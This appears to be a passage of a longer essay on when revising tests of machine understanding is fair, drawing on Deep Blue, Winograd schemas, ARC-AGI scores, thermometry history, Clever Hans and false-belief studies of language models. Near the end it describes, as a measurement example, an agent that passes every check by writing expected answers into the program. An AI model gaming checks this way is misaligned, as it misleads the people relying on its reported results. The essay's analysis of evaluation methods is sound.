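In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, but it was built only for chess and couldn't hold a conversation.

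Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, when an earlier version of Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

Hofstadter's change of mind about chess seems reasonable, though people sometimes cite it as a classic moved goalpost. He had predicted that a program would need general intelligence to play at Deep Blue's level. Deep Blue played that well without it, so he publicly gave up the claim that the two were connected. Anyone could see that Deep Blue did nothing but play chess, so his reason didn't depend on a dislike of computers.

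Whether Deep Blue understood *chess* is a separate question. A common argument that it didn't was that it relied on brute force, trying enormous numbers of moves. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* answers that the brain is also a product of brute force, if not in how we solve problems then in how evolution shaped us. That doesn't help much, because the objection was about how Deep Blue chose its moves, not where it came from.

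Later programs provide a better check. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, beat the leading chess program while examining about a thousandth as many positions. Anyone who denied that Deep Blue understood chess on the grounds that it searched so much should have given AlphaZero more credit. If they didn't, the amount of searching can't have been their real objection.

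### Trophies and suitcases

In 2012 the computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed replacing the Turing test with questions about pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. For example, the examiner gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and asks what is too big. The answer is the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" in both the sentence and the question changes the answer to the suitcase. Both versions have the same grammar, so answering correctly seems to require knowing how things fit inside other things.

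The proposers of the Winograd Schema Challenge wanted sentences that people find easy and that a program can't solve by checking which words tend to occur together. They expected a machine to do well only if it did something we would call thinking in a person. In a 2016 contest the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019 language models scored above 90%. Davis and Morgenstern, two of the proposers, later co-wrote a review titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

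Some of the sentences had a flaw that the proposers had tried to exclude. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can pick the lions merely because "lions" and "predators" often occur together. Anyone could have noticed this in 2012, before any machine had done well on the test.

Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, examined a wider group of coreference tests. Coreference is when two expressions refer to the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" do in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school." Porada found that the standard tests use competing definitions of coreference and sometimes rank the same models differently. Language models that did well on Winograd schemas, which are designed to be hard, did relatively poorly on some pronouns in ordinary documents, although researchers had assumed that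 a model that could handle the hard sentences could handle ordinary ones. Small changes to a test also caused failures that one wouldn't expect from a person.

This looks like a fair revision, partly because Porada's extra task was supposed to be easier, and a critic who only wanted to exclude machines would more likely have chosen a harder one. People also meet the new standard, since they routinely work out what ordinary pronouns refer to. The models date from 2024 or earlier, though, so anyone citing these failures against a current model should repeat the tests first.

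### Three versions of a puzzle

The ARC-AGI series is the clearest recent case, because its makers have replaced their own test twice. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. A system can become skilled at a task through enormous amounts of practice, but Chollet thought intelligence lay in how efficiently it acquires new skills.

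| Version | Launched | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1: grid puzzles | 2019 | GPT-3, 0% (2020) | OpenAI's o3, 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2: harder grid puzzles | March 2025 | o3, 3% (May 2025) | Contest winner, 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions | March 2026 | Leading models, under 1% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 70.3% or 100% (November 2026) |

The reason for making the second version predates o3's success, though its release three months afterward looks suspicious. In a 2020 contest, the best program solved only about 20% of the hidden puzzles, but the entries together solved 49%, mostly by trying huge numbers of possible rules. Chollet concluded that brute force could solve about half of the puzzles. For the new version, the makers kept only puzzles that at least two of the people they tested had solved within two attempts.

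In December 2024 Chollet denied that o3 had general intelligence, and wrote that we will know it has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This commits him to a standard, but a loose one, because test makers can keep revising their tests for as long as they can find such tasks.

The third version changed the kind of task. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* explains that the first two measured "passive" intelligence, whereas the third makes a system adapt to an interactive environment. Nobody tells the system the environment's rules or goal, so it has to learn them by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve every environment.

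The same post says that "as frontier AI capabilities advance, our benchmarks must advance with them." This fits the purpose of the series, which ARC Prize designs to measure the gap that remains between current AI and a system that can acquire any skill as efficiently as a person can, though out of context it sounds like an admission that the makers move the goalposts. Because each version focuses on what AI still can't do, the first scores will be low almost by design. A score under 1% in March 2026 showed that models were bad at these games, but not that they had covered less than 1% of the distance to general intelligence.

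Results since then have raised a different problem: the same model can score very differently depending on the test set-up. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. ARC Prize published that figure alongside a score of 62.7% for the same model. The model got the lower score on the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It got the higher score with an adapter for OpenAI's models, which also let it keep its earlier reasoning from one request to the next. On 18 November TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score, along with users' complaints about the model's failures. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that this model also needed the adapter for its score and got 70.3% without it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon showed an even larger difference,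 97.5% against 49.8%.

A person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and it would be odd to make them rely on written notes instead. So the higher figure is probably the better guide to what the system can do. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all run under the same conditions. Either choice is reasonable if the examiner makes it before seeing the scores. A defender of the system who picks whichever set-up gives the higher score is also moving the goalpost, by making the test easier to pass.

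ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of symbolic rules. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, called this vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), because he had argued for such world models for nearly a decade. He considered Astra's score impressive but not proof of general intelligence, and suspected that people would find "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. Marcus gave the system credit and made a prediction, which many critics don't do. But people can find plenty of problems with any system, so his prediction could hardly fail. It would have been much more useful if he had listed specific tasks and an expected success rate.

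### Sixteen philosophers

In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) observed people revising their standards over three years. The researchers recruited 16 Chinese-speaking philosophers and philosophy students in 2023. Each year the participants wrote questions that they thought would best separate a human answer from a machine's. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one question, and an OpenAI model answered all of them. The participants then used a marking scheme they had drawn up themselves to rate the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing who or what had written them.

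| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model did better on all six qualities, including originality, where it averaged 3.8 and the professors 3.6.

The interviews showed a different trend. In 2023 one participant called ChatGPT "a sophisticated parrot". A year later most participants accepted it as a useful assistant, but by 2025 they were denying on principle that it could think philosophically. One said that a model can analyse Kant's "thing-in-itself", the reality Kant placed beyond all possible experience, but can't feel cut off from it as people do when life frustrates them. Another said that AI always works within a given framework and never questions it. In questionnaires, the participants' opinion of AI's philosophical abilities rose from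 2023 to 2024 and then dipped in 2025, the year they rated its answers above the professors'.

Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes the published 2026 version of the study. His cynical reading is that the philosophers were defensively moving the goalposts and being stubbornly inconsistent. The researchers suggest, more kindly, that working with AI made the philosophers think harder about which parts of philosophy they consider human, such as bodily experience and the willingness to question one's own concepts. Weinberg suspects that both explanations are partly true.

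The cynical reading is strongest on originality. The participants chose the questions and the marking scheme, insisted in interviews that the model could not be original, and then gave it the higher mark for originality. Even so, the model scored lowest on originality and had its smallest lead there, 0.2 points compared with 0.4 to 0.7 on the other qualities. So the participants seem to have correctly identified the model's weakest quality but overestimated how weak it was.

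The kinder reading fits some of their other complaints. One participant had attacked a model's argument about free will and found that the model repeated itself or brought in irrelevant theories. The blind test scored finished answers, not how well a model defends them, so a participant could consistently rate the answers highly and make this complaint. The view that philosophy requires having a life of one's own is a claim about what philosophy is, so high marks for an essay can't refute it.

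The study is too small to be strong evidence. It began with 16 participants, nine of them students, and only 12 participants remained by the third year. Meng and colleagues report no significance tests, and a difference of 0.2 on a five-point scale could easily be due to chance. The professors answered only one question each, so an unusually hard question could have lowered their average. The researchers paid participants only 40 yuan a year, about six US dollars, so the professors may not have done their best work.

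### Two ways to assume the answer

A person can also settle the dispute before any test by choosing a definition that guarantees the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes how, in 2023, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. They could choose from more than seventy definitions of intelligence already in the technical literature.

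Some people define understanding as whatever machines lack. The computer scientist Larry Tesler once remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Hardly anybody offers this as a serious definition, but it can slip in through words like "real" and "genuine". Suppose a model explains correctly why a bridge collapsed, and a critic says that this isn't *real* understanding. If the critic can't say what is missing, except that a machine gave the explanation, then the argument runs:

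1. Real understanding is something that no machine has.
2. This system is a machine.
3. Therefore it doesn't really understand.

The conclusion follows only because the first premise already assumes it. Anyone who argues this way has no reason to keep proposing tests, since no result could change their conclusion.

Others define understanding as passing the tests. On this definition, LOOK-UP stops understanding falling objects if the examiner adds a question about 2.5 seconds, even though the program hasn't changed.

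A definition doesn't beg the question just because it favours one side. Searle argued that programs can't understand, and a critic can look for a mistake in his argument. Someone who equates understanding with an ability can still admit that a particular test measures that ability badly.

People can also assume the answer by choosing which tests count after they see the results. Suppose a system understands a subject well enough to pass 95% of fair tasks. If it attempts 100 tasks, and success on one doesn't affect the others, its chance of passing them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A critic who looks for a failure will almost certainly find one, and can then claim that this task was the one that really required understanding. A company can likewise publish only the successes.

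### Marks of a fair revision

Making a test stricter is fair if the reason doesn't depend on who passed it. The sentence about the lions was a poor test whether a child or a computer answered it, and brute force could solve half of the first ARC puzzles years before o3 solved them. The reason can still be about how a system passed. It matters if a model had already read the answers, just as it would if a student had. But deciding that a test is too easy only because a machine passed it is moving the goalpost.

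People who understand the subject should also be able to meet the new standard. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will focus on tasks that require new ideas. The earlier versions used puzzles that people had solved, and the new one will be a fair successor if ordinary people can do its tasks too. If only a few exceptional inventors can, a model's failure won't show that it lacks understanding, because most people who understand things would fail too.

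Critics should say in advance what a pass would show. Hofstadter and "The Winograd Schema Challenge" both did this, so we can tell that they were wrong. One pass doesn't have to settle everything. A critic could write beforehand that success would raise their estimate of the chance that the system understands from 10% to 30%, and name the rival explanation that would still need ruling out. If the system passes and they stay at 10%, others can ask why.

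Finally, critics should be willing to apply the new standard to people and animals they already credit with understanding. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been relying on tiny movements people made unintentionally. Pfungst's stricter test was fair, and people accepted that the horse couldn't do arithmetic.

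People who passed the old test don't always have to lose credit when a machine exposes a flaw in it. As with the haikus, a test can work well for people and still miss a machine's mistakes. But if critics make something a *condition* of understanding, it has to apply to everyone. If understanding philosophy requires questioning its basic framework, many students with good degrees don't understand philosophy. If understanding where a ball has gone requires being able to explain it in words, a dog that runs behind the sofa to fetch the ball doesn't understand where it went. A critic can accept these consequences, but one who makes an exception for the dog needs a reason that doesn't also apply to the machine.

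## How tests can be tightened step by step

Anyone who proposes a better test of understanding has to explain how they know it is better. They can't check it against a standard sample of understanding, the way a shopkeeper checks a scale against a standard weight, because nobody has one. The people who built the first thermometers had the same problem with heat, and how they dealt with it is a fairly good guide for people who test language models.

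### Thermometers with nothing to check them against

At first, people judged temperature only by touch, as the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Then they built thermoscopes, instruments that show whether one thing is hotter than another but give no numbers. People trusted thermoscopes at first because they mostly agreed with touch, but later used them to correct it. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. It can't be both, and a thermoscope gives a single reading, so people trusted the instrument over their hands.

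To put numbers on a temperature scale, scientists needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water. These points varied more than they had hoped. As Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the best thermometers of the 1770s differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Scientists eventually used steam at a standard pressure as a steadier reference point.

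Even thermometers that agreed at freezing and boiling disagreed in between. NYU lecture notes on Chang's book give these readings for three liquids at the same temperatures:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms, you would need a thermometer that you already trusted. In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault took on the easier question of whether thermometers of one kind agree when you change something that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of each other when he varied the density of the air. The temperature of an oven doesn't depend on the glass in the thermometer, so Regnault had a good reason to prefer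 air thermometers, though he hadn't proved that they were right.

Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". Scientists start from the standard they have, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that the apparent circularity is harmless because scientists refine their answers to "what is temperature?" and "what measures it?" together, and each round makes the instruments and the theory fit each other better.

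### How far the comparison goes

Our ordinary judgements about who understands what are a starting point, as the sense of touch was for measuring temperature. We start out confident that a good surgeon understands anatomy and that a recording of a lecture doesn't. If a new test's results match our judgements in such clear cases, we have some reason to trust it, and can then use it to correct our judgements in less clear ones. Testers can also copy Regnault by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the names in a story. If the scores change a lot, the test is partly measuring something other than understanding.

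Agreement between tests is weaker evidence if the tests share a bias. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. According to Chang, whom NYU quotes, the methods of Wedgwood's critics were no better established than his, and the main strength of those methods was that they agreed with each other. Twenty benchmarks made from the same websites could also agree perfectly while all measuring memory instead of understanding.

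The comparison may also fail because understanding, unlike temperature, may be more than one quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses concepts such as poverty that are too many-sided for a single scale, so researchers need a set of measures and must choose among them to suit their purpose. The psychologist Joel Michell, quoted by Larroulet Philippi in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, warns that the success with temperature doesn't show that everything that comes in degrees is a quantity. Chang and Barwich (2015) are more hopeful, arguing in *Sensory Measurements* that tests of people's sense of smell face the same problems as physical measurements and can overcome them in the same way. Larroulet Philippi thinks the objection gives the optimists no good reason to give up, but that they still have a lot to prove.

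This matters little for understanding, because a tester can find out whether a system passed by a particular trick without assigning a number to its understanding. Two tests can also give different results and still measure the same thing, as mercury and alcohol thermometers did with temperature. But if a system still explains haikus well and writes them badly after both tests have been repaired, researchers should report the two results separately instead of averaging them.

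The tester's job is also harder than Regnault's. Publishing a thermometer's design doesn't change the water being measured, but developers can train a model on a published test, and the test may then no longer be a good measure of understanding.

### One rival explanation at a time

The tester names an explanation for the system's success other than understanding, then looks for a case where the two predict different results. They try that case on the system and on people who understand the subject, who should be able to pass. If the system passes, the tester crosses off that explanation and looks for the next one.

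A question is useful when two explanations of a system's success imply different answers to it, even if the question is easy. The table of falling objects failed on the question about 2.5 seconds, and the program that drew straight lines between the table's entries failed on the question about half a second. A thousand more questions about whole seconds would have made the test longer, but a big enough table would still have passed it.

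### Clever Hans

Oskar Pfungst used the method on Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. People had already considered the most obvious rival explanation, that his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was cheating, but Hans could perform when von Osten was absent. Pfungst's explanation was that Hans picked up the answer from whoever asked the question. Hans would then tap the same number as if he had done the arithmetic whenever the questioner knew the answer, so almost none of his public performances could show which explanation was right.

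In his 1907 book *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes asking the horse questions to which nobody present knew the answer. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could know the total. They then repeated the sum with both numbers known.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner didn't |
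|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial together, so nobody could blame Hans's failures on his being tired or upset. He also had to watch for bystanders who might give away the answer. Hans answered 4 of 14 calendar questions correctly, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew the answers to those. Hans failed on more distant dates, for which the keeper didn't know the answers either.

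These trials showed that Hans depended on somebody else, but not how. Von Osten believed that the horse could hear questions that people said only in their heads. In his trials, Hans was right 28 times out of 28 when the supposed sound could reach him, and wrong 19 times out of 20 when something blocked it. Pfungst repeated the trials and found that Hans sometimes answered correctly with the sound supposedly blocked. Hans did just as well when Pfungst didn't even say the question in his head, so the cue had to come later, while the horse was tapping.

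Next Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials where he could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 where he certainly couldn't. He wore the blinders in both sets of trials, so discomfort doesn't explain the difference. By then Pfungst had noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Anyone who knew these signals could make Hans tap any number they liked.

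Pfungst's experiments also revealed a real ability. Hans couldn't count, but he could follow movements that other spectators never noticed.

### What a second test adds to the odds

In the earlier calculation, the odds that a machine understood were 2 to 1 after it passed a written test, because a machine without understanding had an even chance of passing. Suppose a machine without understanding could have passed because it had seen similar questions. The tester writes a second, independent test with questions unlike any in the machine's training text, and a machine that relies on old questions passes it only 1 time in 20. A pass then multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, which raises them to 40 to 1.

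Here are the same figures for 400 machines, if those that understand always pass:

| | Understand | Don't understand | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 200 | 200 | 1 to 1 |
| Passed the first test | 200 | 100 | 2 to 1 |
| Passed both tests | 200 | 5 | 40 to 1 |

An examiner who required odds of 20 to 1 would now credit the machine with understanding. But as with the critic's three tests, this conclusion holds only if the second test doesn't share the first one's flaws.

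Suppose 100 machines passed the first test without understanding, 80 by relying on old questions and 20 by relying on a quirk of wording that the new test shares. Then 4 of the 80 pass the new test, and so do all 20 of the others. That leaves 200 machines that understand and 24 that don't, a ratio of about 8 to 1. Adding more new questions with the same quirk would barely improve that ratio.

### False belief: the history up to 2024

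The best-documented sequence of this kind for language models concerns false beliefs. Some of the test stories are like the one about Maxi, whose chocolate somebody moves while he is out. In others, a container is mislabelled. Sam, for example, finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label. To say what Sam thinks is in the bag, you have to keep her belief separate from the facts.

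In February 2023 the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 had solved 93% of theory-of-mind tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds. The classic stories are all over the internet, so he had used newly written ones to guard against the model answering from memory. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), he told readers that either the models could track what others believe, or psychologists' tests didn't measure that ability as well as everyone had thought.

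Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, suspected that the models had learned the usual pattern of these stories, in which the character is always wrong. A new story with the same pattern couldn't test for that, so he made small changes that reverse the right answer (*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, 2023). In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. In others she can't read the label, or a friend she trusts has told her what is inside. GPT-3.5 still answered as if she had been fooled.

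Ullman concluded that testers should start out sceptical and that a striking failure should outweigh a good average. Starting out sceptical seems right, and it resolves Kosinski's dilemma, because a test can work well on children and badly on a machine that has read thousands of stories with the same twist. But people make striking mistakes too, so testers need to know how often people fail the same altered story before they let one failure outweigh many successes.

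Kosinski's final version, from 2024, was much stricter, with 11 models and 40 tasks. Each task had eight stories: one with a false belief, three close variants in which the character isn't mistaken, and a reversed version of each of these four. A model had to get all eight right. One that always answered with the label would fail whenever somebody had told Sam the truth, and one that guessed between two answers each time would pass only one task in 256 (2⁸). The GPT-3.5 model that had scored 93% now solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) puts about level with six-year-olds. The shape of the stories therefore explained much of the first result, but GPT-4 had an ability that it couldn't explain.

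Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. The tests covered false beliefs, hints, irony and faux pas. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs but did badly on faux pas, where LLaMA2 did better than people. In a typical faux pas story, a visitor calls some curtains horrible when the host has just bought them. Asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't give enough information to tell.

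Strachan and colleagues looked for rival explanations of both results. When they asked whether it was *more likely* that the visitor knew or didn't know, GPT-4 chose correctly, so its low score came from not committing to an answer. They then varied how likely it was in each story that the speaker knew. LLaMA2's advantage proved illusory, and they suspect that the model was biased towards answering that people don't know things. The first scores alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

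In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered Ullman's transparent-bag story one step at a time to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* adds that stating such inferences outright removed many of the errors, and suggests that a system that has learned only from text may find them harder because it has never seen a transparent bag.

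That reasonably excuses part of the failure, because you can understand beliefs well without knowing what a certain kind of plastic looks like. But knowing that people who see a thing usually come to know about it is part of understanding minds, so a model that must be told this lacks some of the understanding being tested.

### False belief since 2025

In all those tests the model read about somebody and answered a question. A rival explanation is that it could describe beliefs in a story but not use them in dealing with anyone. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) tested this with a persuasion game. The player has to change another character's choice by revealing the right facts, and so has to find out what the character knows and wants. People did about 11% better than o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. In a second version, where the player was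 told the character's preferences from the start, the model did better than people.

The model planned better than people when it had the information, so its weakness seems to lie in finding out what others want, perhaps because it didn't ask. Without the second version, the result could also be explained by poor planning several moves ahead. The 2026 comparison of explicit and applied questions gave similarly mixed results.

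The newest step is to examine what happens inside the models. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, November 2026) considers three explanations for success on false-belief stories: mechanisms specialised for reasoning about other minds, memory of familiar stories, and more general mechanisms. The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small Chinese model, and did some of the analysis on Google's Gemma-2-27B-it.

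They compared false beliefs with false photographs. If someone photographs a cat on a chair and the cat moves to the sofa, the photograph still shows it on the chair. The photograph is out of date, like Maxi's belief, but it has no point of view. Sahin and colleagues found a group of attention heads, components that carry information between parts of a text, that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The heads showed the same pattern for beliefs and for photographs. They even showed it on tasks about aliasing, which involve no story and no ordinary language. (An alias is a second name for the same stored item in a computer program. It keeps up when the item changes, whereas a copy goes out of date.)

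This counts against the idea that the models only remember how such stories go. It also means that some of their success isn't specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also do something specific to beliefs. In people, a grasp of outdated records isn't enough for understanding false beliefs. Alan Leslie and Laila Thaiss reported in 1992 that most of the autistic children they tested passed a false-photograph task, although many failed a false-belief task.

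The remaining rival explanation is that a model detects outdated records of any kind and treats a belief as one more record. Researchers could test this with cases where beliefs and photographs behave differently. Sam's belief changes when a friend phones her, or when she notices popcorn crumbs beside the bag, but a photograph in her pocket doesn't. A model that only tracked outdated records should do worse on these stories than on matching ones about photographs. The leading models may well pass, and researchers ought to check whether they use the same attention heads.

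### Advice from research on infants and animals

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She wants to borrow methods from researchers who study babies and animals, since they also have to test understanding without relying on their subjects' own reports. Her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* sets out six principles.

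She starts with the tester's own reactions. A monkey that seems to grin happily is terrified, and a fluent chatbot can mislead us in the same way. Testers should therefore distrust their favourite hypothesis and design control experiments that could disprove it. In a 2007 study, babies as young as six months watched a wooden circle with googly eyes struggle up a hill. A triangle pushed it up, and in another scene a square pushed it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer helpers.

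In 2012 another group noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill after the triangle had helped it, and suggested that the babies might just like the bouncing. When the circle bounced only in the scene with the unhelpful shape, the babies' preference changed, and when it bounced in both scenes, they split evenly. One of the original researchers replied in 2015 that the new scenes made it harder to see what the circle was trying to do. In 2024 a repeat of the study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. A better experiment may still find one, but each round of this 17-year process tested a specific claim. Mitchell complains that AI research does too little of this and that reviewers tend to dismiss it as "incremental".

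Her next principle is to vary the questions. The scrambled-alphabet puzzles came from her work with Martha Lewis, and their strongest feature is that people were tested on them too and did about as well as on the ordinary version. She also asks testers to be curious about how a system gets its answers. Her group gave reasoning models a simpler variant of the ARC puzzles and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the grid was right, the rule was the intended one about 70% of the time for models and about 90% for people. The models received each colour as a number, and in one puzzle Gemini based its rule on the sizes of those numbers, which people looking at the colours couldn't have done.

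A stated rule doesn't prove how a system reached its answer. But in Mitchell's experiment, the models' rules nearly always matched their grids, even when both were wrong, so the rules probably had some connection to how the models produced the grids.

The last two principles guard against deciding too quickly that a system does or doesn't understand. Testers should separate competence from performance, because a baby who doesn't look for a hidden toy may know that it still exists but be unable to organise the search. They should also study errors and publish disappointing results. If a model gets 88% on a test, testers may learn more about how it works from the 12% it got wrong. Mitchell prefers more rigorous tests to harder ones, and the false-belief work supports her, since a model that had passed most of the ordinary stories failed when the bag was transparent.

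### The same result by different routes

Errors are less useful for telling two systems apart when both succeed equally often. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) discusses AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Suppose two agents are each asked to fix a bug, and both of their programs pass every check. One agent has repaired the fault, while the other has written the expected answers into the program for the cases the checks cover.

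In their notation, π is an agent's strategy, M is its score, and φ is a property we care about, such as whether it found the cause of the bug. If two strategies have

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B)

then the score doesn't *identify* the property. The tester needs a further measure, based on what the agents do, that comes out differently whenever the property differs.

One way to tighten a test is to change the agent's surroundings. Imagine two shopping agents, one that works out what the customer wants and one that recommends whatever has high ratings. If customers buy what both suggest, a tester can't tell the agents apart by their sales. But the tester can change the ratings, keep the customer's wishes the same, and see which agent's recommendations change. Cherep and colleagues built software that alters shopping pages before an agent sees them. They report that leading agents were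 far more sensitive than people to prices, ratings and small nudges.

It matters which changes the tester makes, because a system can handle a change better than another without understanding the task better. In one comparison that Cherep and colleagues cite, simulated robots learned to walk using sensors, while a much simpler controller repeated a fixed rhythm. Both did well on the usual benchmarks. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained robots got much worse, but the simple controller kept going because it didn't use any sensors.

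So a steady score is a good sign only when the change shouldn't matter, as with a change of glass in Regnault's thermometers. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer when the bag became transparent, which was a bad sign because that change should have mattered. A good set of variations includes both kinds of change, and giving people the same test can show which kind each one is.

### When tightening can stop

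Regnault could always have varied something else, such as the shape of the bulb. Granados Mateo says that there was no final proof, and that somebody had to judge when the agreement was good enough to continue the work. The same is true of testing for understanding, but testers can say more about what that judgement involves.

Testing can stop when no live rival explanation predicts a different result. A rival explanation is live if someone can say how it works, if it fits what we know about the system, and if it hasn't already failed a fair test. A lookup table the size of the universe isn't a live explanation for any real machine. The idea that a model relies on the usual shape of a story was live in 2023, but it no longer is for any model that handles all the altered versions.

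One objection is that the testing would never end. Even if a model deals correctly with labels, friends, crumbs and transparent bags, a critic can always say that it has some other trick, and no one can rule out every trick that anyone might think of.

The objection that a system passed by "some other trick" can't be tested until the critic says what the trick is and where it would fail. One could make the same objection about any child who passes. If the critic does name a trick, testers should take it seriously and start again, so any decision to stop testing is provisional. Scientists likewise relied on air thermometers for decades without proof that air was the right choice, and they could have changed their minds if the readings had started to disagree.

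People will still disagree about who has the burden of proof. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan held that we shouldn't credit an animal with a higher ability if a lower one explains what it does. Ullman's scepticism about models is similar. Frans de Waal, who studied apes, warned that researchers often fail to find an ability because they used the wrong method. Both ideas are compatible with the stopping rule. Morgan's gives testers a reason to look for simpler explanations, and de Waal's gives them a reason to check whether a flawed test caused a failure.

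Each new rival explanation must also account for everything the system has already done. A trick that only matches labels is easy to describe and detect. But if the proposed process also tracks what Sam has seen, predicts when she would believe her friends and what she would conclude, and works out what to tell her to change her mind, it is hardly a trick, and the critic may be describing how the system understands beliefs.

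Some critics will accept that description and still deny that the system understands. If they also expect it to get every further story about Sam right, the dispute is only about what the word "understanding" means, as it was with Chatbot Z.
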